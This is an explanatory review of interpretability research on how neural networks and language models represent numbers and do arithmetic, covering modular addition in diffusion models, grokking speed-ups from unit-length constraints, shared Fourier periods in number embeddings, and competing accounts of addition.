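A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained such models to add modulo 23. The handwritten letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. The model received pictures of two letters and had to draw the letter for their sum. If 3 + 6 was missing from the training set, so was 6 + 3, so the model could not use the shortcut that He and colleagues had seen in their memorizing networks.

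In the simpler experiment, each number always had the same picture. A one-layer transformer memorized the training pairs and generalized much later. Its attention layer used four frequencies, 1, 3, 7 and 9, and the preactivations of the next layer contained mostly products of waves. For example, along the direction for cos(α + β) at frequency 1, Kim and colleagues measured 138,910 cos α cos β − 139,849 sin α sin β, which by the angle-addition identity is nearly proportional to cos(α + β). In each of the eight directions, the expected products explained 87% to 96% of the variance.

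In the diffusion model, attention does much of the multiplying before the nonlinear function, as in the original account of the Clock. McCracken and colleagues found mostly simple neurons at the corresponding point in their transformers. The two results are hard to compare because the diffusion model has a noisy picture in the answer position and a different training objective. The measurements also come from fits rather than interventions.

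Kim and colleagues then used 256 different pictures for each number. The original architecture no longer generalized, even when they made it wider. When they added a layer before attention, that layer grouped pictures of the same letter together, and the model reached 94% accuracy on unseen pairs. A standard two-layer model could also learn to generalize.

To find out when the model does the arithmetic, the researchers replaced the half-finished answer with a noisy picture of a wrong letter and let the model continue. Early in the 50 steps, it could change the picture to the correct letter. From step 20 onward, it only cleaned up the wrong one. At about the same point, the model's internal activity stopped concentrating on a few frequencies. Across several moduli and two sets of handwritten characters, the timing of this change predicted when the model stopped correcting the letter, with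 an R² of 0.84. The model therefore seems to compute the answer early and use the remaining steps to draw it.

### Does built-in geometry speed up learning?

If a network needs circular structure to generalize, building that structure in should help it generalize sooner. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) tested this on transformers trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. The main change was to rescale the vectors passed between layers to length 1, so that only their direction could carry information. The output weights also had a fixed length. Some networks were also given explicit circles by starting ten entries of each number's embedding as cosines and sines at five frequencies.

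| Network | Mean epochs to generalize, lower learning rate | Mean epochs to generalize, higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54,160 | 7,800 |
| Unit length, with weight decay | 2,400 | 1,560 |
| Unit length, without weight decay | 2,480 | 820 |
| Unit length and circles, with weight decay | 2,120 | 800 |
| Unit length and circles, without weight decay | 2,100 | 711 |

At the lower learning rate, fixing the lengths made generalization more than 20 times as fast, and adding the circles cut the remaining time by only 12% to 15%. A sphere in 128 dimensions has no preferred circle or frequency, so most of the gain came from removing length as a way to store information, not from supplying the waves. Raising the learning rate also made the standard network generalize about seven times as fast.

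Yildirim suggests that the constraint steers networks toward the Clock and away from the Pizza, which the paper describes as relying on memorization. The experiments don't establish that the constraint has this effect. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks answered unseen sums correctly, so they had not merely memorized the table. Yildirim kept only the five strongest frequencies in the logits, and accuracy stayed above 99%, but a Pizza with five frequencies could pass this test too. In a separate experiment, Yildirim gave every symbol equal attention, the setting in which Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza, and all ten standard networks generalized without the usual delay.

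The unit-length constraint did not help with permutations. On S₅, standard networks generalized in eight of ten runs, after about 40,000 epochs on average. In all 20 runs with unit-length vectors, the networks memorized their training pairs but had not generalized after 100,000 epochs. Yildirim attributes this to a mismatch between the sphere and the structure of the group, without claiming that the two are incompatible. The explanation is incomplete, because the matrices of the standard representation also preserve length. The interventions in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* sped up learning on S₅, but they supplied the right features, while the sphere only restricted how a network could encode them.

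### The same periods in many language models

Studies of language models usually describe a wave by its period, the number of steps before it repeats. Over the numbers 0 to 999, for example, a wave of frequency 100 has period 10, so it has the same value at 7, 17 and 27.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Convergent Evolution*. They took the embedding of every number that a model treats as a single token, or unit of text, and applied a Fourier transform across the numbers. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined. These included transformers such as GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures, and older word embeddings.

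This is more agreement than modular addition networks show, since their frequencies vary with the random seed. Written numbers lack the symmetry that makes all frequencies equivalent modulo a prime, because people use round numbers more often and the last digit repeats every ten numbers.

Fu and colleagues found the same peaks without a model, in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text. They therefore added a stricter test, which measures how well a linear classifier can predict a number's remainder from its embedding. The score is Cohen's κ, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect classification. They trained a transformer, an LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network) and a Gated DeltaNet (a newer kind) on 10 billion tokens of the same web text. For remainders after division by 10, the transformer scored 85% and the Gated DeltaNet 78%. The LSTM did no better than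 guessing, although its wave components for period 10 were stronger than the transformer's.

A simple case from their proof shows how this can happen. Write a number below 1,000 as n = 10m + r, where r is the last digit, and give it the single coordinate 5r + Bm. If B is 0.03, numbers with the same last digit form a tight cluster, and a linear classifier can separate all ten clusters. If B is 60, the last digits cycle from 0 to 9 repeatedly along the line. A linear classifier can divide the line into at most ten intervals, so it gets at most 10.9% of the numbers right. The strength of the waves that repeat every ten numbers is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the average position of each last digit.

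Fu and colleagues also changed the training text to find out where the usable structure comes from. Replacing each number with a random one, drawn according to how common the numbers are, left the peaks intact but reduced the classifier to chance accuracy. When they swapped in sequences of numbers from other documents, the transformer's score for period 10 fell from 85.4% to 28.8%. When no number could interact with another, the score was 45.0%. Both the words around a number and the other numbers nearby therefore contribute to the usable structure.

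In larger pretrained models, the classifier succeeds almost perfectly for 2, 5 and 10, but the models differ on other remainders:

| Model | Parameters | κ for 2 | κ for 3 | κ for 5 | κ for 7 | κ for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99.4% | −3.5% | 98.5% | −9.4% | 99.9% |
| Mamba | 2.8 billion | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 5.7% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | −10.2% | 100% |
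| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 100% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 84.4% | 99.9% |

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reached a stronger conclusion from eight models in the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. All eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number embeddings. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff with perfect agreement, but a list that long is very unlikely to match by chance. It may match because the models were trained on similar text, since how often each number appears in text is enough to produce peaks at the same frequencies.

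Their intervention provides better evidence that the models use the waves. When a model was about to get a multiplication or division problem wrong, the researchers shifted its internal activity toward the wave pattern for the correct answer. With the strength of the shift tuned for each layer and operation, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. Later layers can evidently use an answer in this form. But the researchers had to supply the correct answer, so the experiment can't show how a model would compute it.

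### Adding with waves, or with many small rules?

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". The numbers went up to 260, and the trained model answered 99.74% of unseen questions correctly. Its scores for possible answers could be broken down into waves. Waves with long periods raised the scores of answers of about the right size, and waves with short periods raised the scores of those with the right remainder, such as even numbers when the answer was 108. The five strongest waves together were enough to single out 108.

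The researchers then filtered out some of the waves in different parts of the model. Removing the long periods from the attention layers, or the short ones from the feed-forward layers, did no harm. But the model needed both kinds. The feed-forward layers mainly estimated size, and the attention layers mainly worked out remainders. Modular addition does not involve estimating size, because its answers lie on a circle and have no size.

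Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a more specific mechanism. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B sums of two numbers below 100, and the models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them correctly, respectively. They describe each number as lying on a generalized helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

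They tested the helix on GPT-J by changing the first number in a sum, then copying in the activity that belonged to the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34 at the most effective layer. Copying in only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much:

| What they copied in | a + b | a − 23 | a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activity | 8.34 | 7.45 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 5.16 |
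| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.85 |
| Principal components, same number of dimensions | 6.13 | 6.16 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.84 |

The helix preserves more of what the model uses for addition and subtraction than the same number of principal components do, but less of what it uses for multiplication by 1.5. The model's representation of numbers must therefore have some structure that the helix leaves out.

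Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a helix for a + b at the final position in the sum, and took this as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock. The helix is good evidence about the form of the answer, but the Pizza also produces waves in a + b, and a plain sum could produce the helix's straight part. The fit therefore doesn't show that the models use the Clock.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had given a very different account. As Kantamneni and Tegmark describe it, the paper claims that language models do arithmetic with heuristics in specific neurons, not with a definite algorithm. The two accounts may overlap. If a neuron raises the logits of all even answers whenever both inputs are odd, one researcher could call this a narrow rule, and another could call it part of a computation with waves of period 2.

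The two accounts differ on whether the rules add up to a single procedure that covers every sum. In the helix experiments, Kantamneni and Tegmark copied activity only on sums that the model answered correctly. GPT-J gets about a fifth of the sums wrong, so the experiments left out the cases where a patchwork of rules would be most likely to have gaps. A useful test would be to predict GPT-J's specific mistakes from each account. A slightly inaccurate Clock should confuse answers that lie close together on one of its circles, while missing rules should cause errors on the groups of inputs those rules would have covered.

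### When ordinary addition becomes modular

Ordinary addition does not involve taking a remainder, so it is not obvious why a model would need circles. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition alone and found that whether a model uses circles depends on how it splits numbers into tokens.

In one experiment, the numbers had up to nine digits, which the model read in blocks of three. To write the last block of the answer, it had to add the last blocks of the two inputs and keep only the last three digits of the sum, which is addition modulo 1,000. The other blocks work the same way, except that they may also receive a carry. Every network developed the usual peaks, and the classifier could recover the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

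In the other experiment, both inputs and their sum were below 1,000, so each was a single token. These sums are the same under ordinary addition, addition modulo 1,000 and addition modulo 1,111. The peaks varied with the random seed and the training method, and the classifier performed close to chance. This agrees with an earlier result of Zhou and colleagues. Their model used only long periods and was less accurate when it learned single-token addition from scratch. Giving the untrained model the number embeddings of a pretrained one restored perfect accuracy.

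The results also depend on the base. Networks that added in base 15 had readable remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the classifier failed. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, since 10 and 15 are products of two different primes but 16 is a power of 2. Three bases are not much evidence for that explanation, and it doesn't explain why a network adding in base 16 would not at least separate even numbers from odd ones.

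A model trained on ordinary text can learn periodic features for many reasons, including how often round numbers appear, which words appear around them, and sums that span several tokens. So finding the same periods in two models doesn't show which of these produced them, or that both models add in the same way.

The same caution applies to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a much broader claim. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their evidence was overall measures of how similarly models represent the same items. Fu and colleagues asked whether models with similar representations of one concept have also learned the same usable structure. Their LSTM and transformer had not, even though both were trained on the same text.
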